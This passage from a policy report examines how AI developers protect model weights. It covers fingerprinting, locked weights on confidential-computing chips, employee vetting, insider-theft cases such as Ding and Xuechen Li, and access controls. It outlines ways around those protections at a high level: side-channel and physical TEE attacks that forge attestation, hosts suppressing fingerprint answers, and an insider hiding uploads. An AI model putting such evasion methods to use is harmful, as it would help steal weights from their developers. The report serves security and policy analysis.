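Asking 100 questions gives a 99.4% chance of catching a host that hides 5% of its traffic and a 63% chance of catching one that hides 1%. In tests on a model of about 7 billion parameters, the researchers could plant around 1,000 pairs with little loss of accuracy. When they planted up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula assumes that the host does not suppress the planted answers, but Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed that suppressing them is often possible. A person who runs OML 1.0 at home has left no deposit and offers no public service to test, and they can get full answers from the downloaded file without permission.

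### Ways around the lock

A protected chip can leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Chip makers fix these leaks as researchers find them, and developers depend on those fixes. NVIDIA's description of its architecture also excludes flaws in the applications that run inside the protected area, so a bug in the program that serves the model could expose the weights even if the chip works perfectly.

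Physical access is a greater worry for models on customers' premises than for those in the cloud. A cloud company can guard its servers, but a customer that holds the machine may be the party the developer wants to keep out. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. They showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection with inexpensive equipment and, in some cases, recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen signing key, an attacker could forge a report and get a key server to send the model's key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the protection to stop physical attacks.

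Sources differ on how safe the weights are in the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* describes them as encrypted there, while *CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing does not stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights in that memory. The answer may depend on the chip. Nvidia left this memory unencrypted on the H100 and relied on its location inside the chip's package to make it hard to tap. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights across the memory in a secret order, so that a raw copy would be hard to piece together.

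The lock also depends on trusting the chip maker. Nvidia makes the GPU, fuses a signing key into it and runs a service that checks the reports. If Nvidia made a serious mistake, lost control of its factory keys or had to obey a secret government order, a developer might release its weights to machines that only appeared to be safe. The developer also keeps a readable original on its own systems, and a thief who copies that, as NovelAI's intruder did, doesn't need to break the lock.

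### What the customer gives up

Someone with an ordinary copy of a model can use it for as long as the hardware lasts, whatever happens to the developer, but someone with a locked copy needs the developer's continued permission. The developer might withdraw that permission because of misuse, but also because of a price dispute, a bankruptcy or an order from its government.

Users of hosted models have already lost access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding. Customers could buy Fable models again by December, but a hospital or bank that depended on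 Fable 5 in June would have had no time to prepare. A government could give the same order to a company that runs a key server.

A customer can lose a model far faster than it can replace it. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon has to remove Claude from each system piece by piece and put its replacement through strict security reviews. The Pentagon was removing Claude partly because it feared such dependence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its decision by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic under a different law, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary,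 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The fear in the appeals case was about how the supplier trains the model, so a customer could have the same fear about a copy with no kill switch.

The best argument for accepting a lock is that many customers would otherwise get no copy at all. Developers of the most capable closed models do not give banks readable weights, and Turkish banks have to keep their systems and data inside the country. If the model is dangerous, the public also benefits when the developer can disable copies it has shipped.

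How much the customer loses with a locked model depends on what it would have used instead. A company that switches from a hosted model to a locked one on its own premises loses nothing, because the developer could already cut it off, and its data now stays on site. A company that switches from an open-weight model gives up independence in return for a more capable model, but that advantage is shrinking as open models catch up. Amazon launched an open-weight model, Ergo, at the event where it presented the locked version of Claude, according to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026). A cautious customer could keep an open-weight model installed as a fallback.

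The two sides could also negotiate how long each permission lasts. If permissions lasted 90 days and the developer could not cancel them early, a hospital that had just renewed would have three months to find a replacement if the developer refused further renewals. But a criminal who had taken over the hospital's servers could keep using the model for up to three months.

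## What can vetting people before they get access achieve?

Encryption and protected chips do not help against someone whose job gives them the readable weights. A developer can vet such people, which means checking their backgrounds before they get access and sometimes again later. Vetting can stop an applicant who uses a false name or hides a relevant conviction. It is much worse at identifying employees who will later steal, because they are rare and most of them have no plan to steal when they join.

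### The usual checks, and which ones US law allows

Employers normally first confirm a new employee's identity and right to work, then check degrees and past jobs. A company that guards valuable secrets may also check criminal and credit records, ask about foreign ties and hold longer interviews. Federal law requires a company to get the applicant's written permission before buying a background report from an outside agency, and to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. States add their own limits, and the table includes California's because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there.

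| Check | What it can reveal | May a private company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | False names, forged papers | Yes, federal law requires it |
| Degrees, past jobs, references | Invented qualifications, past dismissals | Yes |
| Criminal record | Convictions | Yes, but in California only after a conditional job offer |
| Credit report | Heavy debts | Yes, but in California only for some jobs, including certain jobs with access to trade secrets |
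| Questions about foreign ties | Outside jobs, payments from a foreign government | Yes, if it asks everyone and does not reject people for their national origin |
| Polygraph ("lie detector") | Possibly deception | Generally no, under a 1988 federal law |
| Government security clearance | All of the above in more depth | No, only the government can grant one |

The polygraph ban has exceptions. A company may ask an employee to take a test if it is investigating a particular theft and reasonably suspects that person. Federal agencies may also test some contractors who do secret work for them.

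A security clearance involves the most thorough check. Applicants list their homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, investigators interview people who know them, and officials judge the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances and drug use. A company cannot obtain clearances for staff who work only on its own products. Non-citizens are generally not eligible, which rules out many AI researchers.

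Some employers repeat their checks. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years, and it now also searches records automatically between investigations. PERSEREC (2020), the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, reports that public information online provides relevant and timely data on people who hold or want a clearance. Private companies can read public posts too, but California bars them from demanding the passwords to employees' personal accounts.

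Identity checks matter because some applicants are impostors. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), an article by the US law firm BakerHostetler, warns that criminal networks sometimes place people inside companies under false identities. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that teaches computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He passed four video interviews and a background check because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 found out when his new work laptop began loading malicious software.

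### Why most people a check flags are innocent

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal its weights. It runs a check that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The check flags four of the five thieves. It also flags 5% of the 4,995 honest employees, or about 250 people. The share of flagged people who are thieves is therefore

$$\frac{0.80 \times 5}{0.80 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 4{,}995} = \frac{4}{253.75} \approx 1.6\%$$

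If the company dismissed everyone the check flagged, it would lose about 250 honest employees to remove four thieves, and one thief would remain. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies, but any check has the same problem when thieves are this rare. For half the flagged people to be thieves, the check could wrongly flag only four of the 4,995 honest employees, an error rate of 0.08%.

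The check still gives investigators a much shorter list to work through. A randomly chosen employee has a 0.1% chance of being a thief, while a flagged one has a 1.6% chance. If investigators apply a second check of the same quality to the 254 people on the list, they can expect to flag about three of the four thieves and 12 or 13 innocent people, so about one in five people flagged twice is a thief. But requiring both flags misses 36% of thieves, compared with 20% for one check alone. The second check also helps less if it relies on the same clues as the first, such as debts, because an honest person who looked suspicious the first time will look suspicious again.

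The company can shorten the list by giving fewer people access to the weights. If only 50 employees could copy them, a 5% error rate would produce two or three false alarms, few enough to investigate each properly and fairly.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. US agencies use it to screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed whether this works and calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies, the same one-in-1,000 proportion as in the example above.

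| How the agency sets the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

An agency that wants to catch 80% of the spies has to accept that 16% of its loyal employees will fail the test, about three times the error rate in the example above. If it makes the test more lenient, eight of the ten spies pass and can keep spying, with a test result that suggests they are honest.

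The council thought a real polygraph would do even worse than this. It based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies in which examiners asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes that the researchers had staged. A question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but a screening examiner has to ask vaguer ones, such as whether a person has ever revealed secret information. An honest person may then worry about a careless remark from years ago. People can also learn to control their responses, and a foreign intelligence service could train them.

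The council thought the polygraph could still be useful, because people who believe it works may confess, follow the rules or not apply for the job. It recommended that agencies treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead them to relax other precautions. The ban prevents most AI companies from using the test anyway. The council found that other ways of detecting deception, such as measuring brain activity or analysing facial expressions, had not been shown to work better, so a company would gain little by buying a substitute.

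### When insiders turn

The example of the 5,000 employees assumed that the five thieves already differed from their colleagues when the company checked them. Past espionage cases suggest that this is often untrue of real spies. PERSEREC began collecting American cases in the 1980s, after the arrest of John Walker, who had sold the US Navy's codes for almost two decades.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 of them, about two-thirds, held a security clearance and so had passed the government's vetting. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown. Many of those without one relied on an accomplice who had a clearance, or on what they remembered from an earlier job.

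Herbig's data show that a person can pass a much deeper check than a private company can run and still become a spy, but not that clearances are useless. A spy needs access to secrets, and the government gives that mainly to people with clearances, so most spies would have one even if vetting had kept out nine bad candidates for every one it let through. The data also leave out the people whom vetting turned away and the spies whom nobody has caught.

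Much had changed in these people's lives shortly before they began. Herbig counted personal problems in the preceding six months, using press reports and court records:

| Reported before the person began spying | Number of the 209 |
|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 |
| Marital problems | 20 |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 |
| Separation or divorce | 19 |

A conflict at work or in private life seems to have been the final trigger for 16 people in her data, and a sudden financial crisis for another 16. The true numbers may be higher, because the records often contain nothing about a person's private life. The problems can also come late in a career. Among those who began in 1990 or later, over half were at least 40 years old, so a check done at age 25 would have been badly out of date.

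In a project called Slammer, psychologists questioned imprisoned spies. Fischer, in *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department, reports that none of the 30 they had studied had taken a position of trust intending to spy. Prisoners may prefer to describe themselves as people who went astray, but PERSEREC's later *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) also states that people rarely join an organisation meaning to harm it.

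Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that a serious betrayal normally requires an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome scruples or fear, and a triggering event. An employer can learn a little about an applicant's scruples from references and past conduct. But the job itself provides the opportunity, and the triggering event may be a demotion or a divorce ten years after hiring. Outsiders can also supply the motive. BakerHostetler reports that criminal groups approach dissatisfied or recently dismissed employees on LinkedIn and offer them money.

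Some people do join in order to spy. Herbig describes how a fellow student recruited Ana Montes to spy for Cuba, where she went in 1985 for training that included practice polygraph tests. She then became the top analyst on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Vetting worked better against Glenn Shriver, an American who took money from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA. He lied about those contacts during the agency's screening interviews, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison. An AI company that a foreign state considers worth infiltrating could face applicants like these, but it could not screen them as the CIA does.

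Since most insiders turn after the initial vetting, repeated checks might catch more of them. Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department property or information, and found that 65 had shown at least one warning sign in their behaviour or circumstances before their arrest. Nearly a quarter had told somebody outside the plot what they were doing, and in 32 cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes.

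These numbers are of limited use for prediction because the researchers studied people already known to be guilty and did not count how many loyal employees showed the same signs, which included major life events. If a fifth of honest staff showed them in a given year, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 1,000 people to look into. The two PERSEREC studies also differ on which signs matter. Herbig found debt trouble in a third of her cases, while Jaros and colleagues found that financial problems serious enough to count against a clearance were among the least common signs, and that foreign loyalties and mishandling of protected information were among the most common.

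A manager can still act on such signs without treating anyone as a suspect. Jaros and colleagues recommend helping employees recover after a demotion or suspension, and teaching the people who deliver such news how to calm a conflict. These measures cost little and don't harm the many employees who would never steal anything.

### Linwei Ding

Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to BakerHostetler, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He took more than 1,000 files about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its AI models, including the design of Google's own chips and the network that connects them. The files were not model weights, but prosecutors said they would have let him skip much of the work of designing such a supercomputer.

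According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which hid where the text came from. Weeks after the first uploads, the head of a Chinese AI start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. He spent about five months in China from late October 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company there. He did not tell Google about either business.

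Google noticed further uploads in December 2023. Ding told its investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Google cut off his access and checked its security footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office to make him seem present while he was in China. Police arrested him in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

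A check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since his earliest known uploads and the job offer came about three years later. Repeating the check in early 2023 could have revealed much more if Google had asked every engineer with access to secret designs to declare outside jobs and long stays abroad, then compared the answers with travel bookings and public company records. Ding might have lied, but a false declaration is easier to prove than an intention to steal, and it would have given Google a reason to examine his uploads months earlier.

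The uploads were the most direct evidence. BakerHostetler points out that Ding used his own login and ordinary approved tools, so nothing he did looked like a break-in. Google first caught him by monitoring what left its network rather than by learning more about him.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not proved the charge. By his detention hearing on 19 October, he had not entered a plea and the case had not gone to a grand jury, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises reporting by Fortune.

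Prosecutors allege that on 28 September the engineer hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room where OpenAI's executives met. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and that security footage showed him apparently looking behind the television. Investigators say they found a similar device in his bag, as well as photographs of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. They also say he used an internal OpenAI tool to look up the company's meetings with Saudi officials.

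The filing describes frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026), Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his company shares vested and fully belonged to him. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes that the filing does not state whether the royal told him to plant a recorder or steal anything. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own career, a foreign government or both.

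Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told The National (2026) that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character". He stressed that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and had shown the defence no evidence of either. He also objected to the attention to his client's birthplace. In court the defence argued that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail. Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail.

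OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is weaker than saying he took nothing, but nobody has accused him of taking weights.

An ordinary background check would have shown Alfozan to be an attractive candidate. He had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, internships at Meta and Microsoft, and about ten years in California. The government had given him permanent residence in 2020, which also involves checks. He did not fit the pattern of an employee in debt, since his base salary was $385,000 plus shares.

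The messages are the one thing deeper vetting might have picked up. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, so if the contact began early that year, asking every candidate about dealings with foreign governments or ruling families might have revealed it. He could have answered truthfully and still got the job, since knowing a member of a royal family is neither a crime nor proof of bad intentions. No employer could have read his private messages, and nothing in the public allegations suggests that he planned a recording before he joined.

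If the allegations are true, most of the evidence arose inside the company, on its cameras and in records of what he searched for. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify who had planted the device. If the allegations are false, there was nothing for vetting to find.

### What companies and the government are doing

In June 2024, well before Ding's conviction and Alfozan's arrest, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had increased their screening of staff and applicants because they feared Chinese espionage. Companies rarely say what such screening involves, so outsiders cannot judge how good it is.

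More recent reports concern computer systems more than people's backgrounds. A Reuters article carried by The Indian Express describes years of internal warnings at OpenAI. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. In 2023, researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how easily China could infiltrate the company. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights and that the company keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

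These changes probably do more to prevent theft than another background check would, because they limit what every employee can take, including those the company has no reason to suspect. But they also slow people down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders cannot give up speed for security while competition is so fierce.

The US government has offered help but has not made vetting compulsory. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before a wider release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain that this access comes with protections, including some against insider risk. The scheme itself adds to that risk, because every official who can use an unreleased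 model is another potential insider. The lawyers also advise developers to consider getting security clearances for staff who will take part in the government's classified tests.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from the same month, goes further on vetting company staff. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, or by late October at the latest. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI and may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

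Such help could fill a gap, because an intelligence agency may know that a job applicant has met a foreign spy, which no credit report or former employer would reveal. But the agency might be unable to explain its warning without exposing a source. The company would then have to turn somebody away on evidence that neither it nor the applicant could examine, and a mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, would be hard to correct. The memorandum does not say what happens in such a case, and it leaves the companies free to decline the help.

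On 29 September 2026 the White House presented another executive order and an accord with the AI industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Under that approach, any commitments on insiders would depend on the companies being willing to carry them out.

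### Screening by nationality

Ding was born in China and Alfozan in Saudi Arabia, and some people conclude that AI companies should keep citizens of rival or authoritarian states away from their most valuable secrets. Such governments can threaten a person's relatives at home, appeal to their patriotism or offer them a career that no American company can match. If a foreign state does steal a company's weights, having treated all applicants alike does little to make up for the loss.

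Older spy cases lend this some support. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer examined 148 Americans who spied between 1945 and 1998 and found that 39% had foreign relatives, a much higher share than among people with clearances in general. Of the 30 recruited by a foreign intelligence service, 21 had foreign relatives.

But in most cases the relatives played no part in the recruitment, and most of them lived in or came from friendly countries. About 62% of the spies had volunteered. The data also cover only American citizens, so they cannot show how much riskier a foreign citizen is than an American.

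Even if foreign citizens were much more likely to steal, excluding them would be a very crude check. Suppose that 1,500 of a company's 5,000 employees are foreign citizens, and that three of its five thieves are among them. A foreign employee is then 3.5 times as likely to be a thief as an American one. If the company removed all 1,500, it would lose 1,497 honest people and still have two thieves. By comparison, the imperfect check described earlier wrongly flagged about 250 people and caught four thieves.

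The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about immigration. It found that foreign-born spies did too little harm, relative to the benefits of letting people in, to justify a broad ban on travel and immigration from China, but it supported continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat. The study covers immigration rather than hiring, and a single leak of a frontier model might do more harm than the thefts it counted, so its result does not directly apply to the few jobs that give access to weights.

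Excluding foreign-born candidates would make recruitment much harder. Heuer, writing in the 1990s, cited estimates that a third of Silicon Valley's engineers were foreign-born and that about half of new American doctorates in physics, chemistry and computer science went to foreign-born students. An AI company that turned these people away would lose them to competitors, possibly in the countries it fears. Those who stayed might resent the suspicion, and Heuer lists perceived injustice at work among the things that can push an employee to betrayal.

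Under US law, employers may not reject people because of their national origin, and most may not prefer citizens over permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. OpenAI therefore could not normally have turned Alfozan down for being Saudi or for not yet being a citizen. A company can more easily refuse people on temporary work visas, who have less protection, but it would be excluding them for their immigration status rather than for anything they had done.

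Such suspicion can spread, as it did under the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018. The campaign came to include many academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or posts, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022, when its head of national security said that it had created a harmful perception of bias against people with ties to China. He did not say that the espionage had stopped, and the department later prosecuted Ding.

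A company can address much of the same danger by requiring all staff with access to weights to declare outside businesses, payments from foreign governments and job offers from them, and by dismissing people who lie. Google could have dismissed Ding under such a rule for concealing his Chinese companies, and the rule would apply equally to an American who was secretly working for one. It would not identify an employee whom a foreign government is pressuring by threatening their family. That employee needs a way to tell the company without losing their job, and is less likely to use it if the company already treats their nationality as a reason for suspicion.

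## Which access controls still matter after someone leaves?

An employee who leaves an AI company may take working credentials (such as passwords and keys), copied files, and knowledge of how the company builds its models. The company can cancel the credentials, but it cannot erase files from a private disk or take back the knowledge. The controls that matter most after a departure are therefore those that kept the person from copying the weights while they worked there.

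### Making the weights hard to copy

The simplest control is to let fewer people read the file. If each person with access has a probability *p* of stealing the weights in a given year, and nobody's decision depends on anyone else's, the chance that at least one of *n* people steals them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Nobody knows *p*, the chance that any one person who can copy the weights will steal them in a given year. If it is 0.1%, a company has a 63% chance of at least one theft in a year when 1,000 people can copy the weights, and a 5% chance when 50 can. Even with 50 people, the risk reaches 39% over ten years, so the company needs other controls too.

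Most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. A researcher can test the model by sending questions to an internal service, which runs it on locked servers and returns only the answers. The service can also fine-tune the model on the researcher's data and keep the new weights on the same servers. RAND (2024) recommends that such an interface offer only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, since a mistake in any extra function could expose the weights. An employee could still distil the model by collecting its answers, so RAND also recommends limiting how many requests one login can make.

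Some engineers need the weights file itself, for example to move it to a new data centre. The company can require a second person to approve each such request. If fifty people have access and each has a 0.1% chance a year of being willing to steal, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 5% a year. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so the chance that both members of some pair are willing is about 0.12%. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief can recruit a colleague, borrow a colleague's login or find someone who approves requests without reading them.

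A company can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, one terabyte takes 11.6 days to transfer. Without a limit, it takes just over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The longer transfer gives the security team a chance to notice and stop it, although a thief who first compressed the weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 would need only 2.9 days.

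The limit has to cover all the servers together. If each of 1,000 servers could send 1 MB per second, a thief who controlled them all could send a different piece of the weights from each and finish in 17 minutes. But the model's answers also count toward the limit. At about four bytes per token, a total of 1 MB per second allows some 22 billion tokens a day, which may be too few for the most popular services. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

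Limits on network transfer speed do little to protect smaller files. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports that X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, accused a former engineer of downloading 6 million lines of source code to USB drives. At about 40 bytes per line, the code would take up 240 MB, which could be transferred in four minutes under a limit of 1 MB per second. Copying files to a USB drive also bypasses the network, so a company has to block such drives separately.

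Logs show who opened which file and where they sent it. They are useful only if the people being logged cannot alter them and a person or program checks them soon enough to act.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND combined measures like these into the five levels mentioned earlier, each aimed at a more capable kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Main measures against insiders |
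|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specific to insiders |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Outside the level's scope |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, copy-resistant interface, approval by several people, insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, delays for review, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
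| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, weights on a completely isolated network except when in use by customers |

A company can reach RAND's second security level without defending against its own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At the third level, RAND treats an employee and an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer as similar problems, because both start with legitimate access. That level also requires two independent layers of security, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. The fourth level requires four layers and the fifth requires eight. In 2024, RAND considered the fifth level impossible with the technology then available.

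RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. RAND thought a better interface makes the choice easier, because people who lose direct access to the weights can still do most of their work. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats, although many of the others ran security for AI companies or governments.

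### What the companies say they protect against

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a security standard called ASL-3 to its most capable model. It designed the standard to protect the weights against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, among others. Days before applying it, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders". The second term roughly meant the employees best placed to steal the weights, because they had, or could request, access to the systems that process them.

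Despite the exclusion, Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to the weights and had begun to limit the flow of outgoing data. But it did not promise that these measures would stop a determined employee who worked with the weights every day.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly the second level for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That level does not cover threats from insiders. The framework recommended the third or fourth level for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. These are recommended minimums, and Google may protect its weights better in practice.

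OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to The Indian Express. She did not specify which insiders, or how well the protection works against them. In 2024, OpenAI said that several people must approve access to the storage for its research weights, and that its research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses.

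The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at about RAND's third level or slightly below it. If they are right, both companies are near the point where protection against insiders begins. Companies can revise their policies at any time, as Anthropic did, so a buyer or regulator who relies on a policy should check which insiders the current version covers.

### Access inside OpenAI

Employees could learn a lot from OpenAI's shared code repository without accessing the weights, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices also said it had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on the workplace chat service Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

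Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of some internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

OpenAI denied that the shared repository contains the weights or other critical details of its models. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. After Reuters asked for comment, it announced another internal effort to improve security.

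Broad access for employees also helps outsiders who break into an employee's account. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. If OpenAI's description is right, an intruder could not have taken the weights from that repository, but could have learned a good deal about how OpenAI works.

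### Ending a person's access

A former employee whose credentials still work can do as much damage as a current one. Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco in April 2018. Five months later, he got into its cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its Webex Teams service, which shut down more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks.

Many companies have a central sign-in system, so an administrator can block new logins to dozens of services by disabling one account. But someone who has already logged in may stay logged in. Many services give the browser a token, a piece of data that proves the user has entered their password, and it may work for hours or weeks. The administrator has to cancel those tokens as well.

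Engineers also create keys for programs, such as a script that copies model files to a test server every night. These keys may keep working after the engineer's account has closed. If the administrator deletes them, the programs stop, so the company needs a record of who created each key and what depends on it. It needs the same kind of record for AI agents that an employee has given lasting access to code or storage.

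Keys that several people share are harder to cancel. If ten people know the same key, the company cannot cancel it for only one of them. It has to give a new key to the other nine and to every program that uses the old one, then switch the old one off. Companies may be tempted to postpone this tedious work, which they can avoid by giving each person a separate key.

The company should collect laptops, badges and hardware login tokens. It should keep returned laptops unchanged for a while, because investigators may need them if they later discover a theft. Files on personal phones and home computers are harder to remove. The company can delete them remotely only if it installed its management software on the device and the device connects to the internet.

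Employees can also have company files in personal cloud storage, which the company has no right to open. The company can block uploads there from work computers and ask departing staff to confirm in writing that they have deleted all company files. Even an inspection cannot fully verify this, because someone could have copied the files elsewhere before deleting them.

A departing employee may have accounts on systems run by cloud providers, data suppliers and customers. The company has to tell each of them about the departure, because closing the employee's company account may not close the others. Similarly, a developer that shares weights with approved outsiders needs to know when they leave their organizations. Hugging Face grants access to gated models to individuals, so a researcher who changes jobs may still be able to download files meant for their old laboratory until someone notices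 and withdraws the permission.

### Thefts around resignation

When a company dismisses someone, it can cut off their access at the same time as it tells them. An employee who resigns knows they are leaving before the company does, and may have copied files before giving notice. The company can remove their access to the weights the day they give notice, but it also has to check what they did before then.

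By 2011, CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, had recorded more than 80 cases of insiders stealing intellectual property. Many of these insiders took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving, so CERT recommended monitoring departing staff more closely during that period.

The finding suggests where to look first, but it does not show how likely a departing employee is to steal, because CERT collected only cases of theft and not cases where people left without stealing. It may also overstate the share of thefts that happen near departure, since companies that mainly check resigning employees will mainly detect thefts by that group. Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files more than a year and a half before he left, so a check of his last 30 days would have missed the first year of uploads.

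### Xuechen Li and xAI

Li joined xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model, Grok, and had access to components across all of the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives its version of how he left:

| Date in 2025 | What xAI alleges |
|---|---|
| 23–25 July | Li received the proceeds of selling about $7 million of xAI shares |
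| 25 July | He copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage |
| 28 July | He resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned all company files |
| 11 August | xAI found the copying in a routine review of security logs |
| 14–15 August | With his lawyer present, he admitted taking the files and trying to hide it |
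| 28 August | xAI sued him |

xAI checked its employees' backgrounds, trained them in handling data and used software to detect copying. It alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. The security software's records survived, but nobody acted on them until 17 days after the copying. If xAI had reviewed the previous month's logs when Li resigned, it could have confronted him before his last day. Blocking uploads to personal storage might have prevented the copying altogether.

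The signed statement did not get the files back. According to xAI, Li changed the password of the most important account on the day the company confronted him. He later agreed to let experts search his accounts but did not supply that password, and his lawyer said Li could not remember it.

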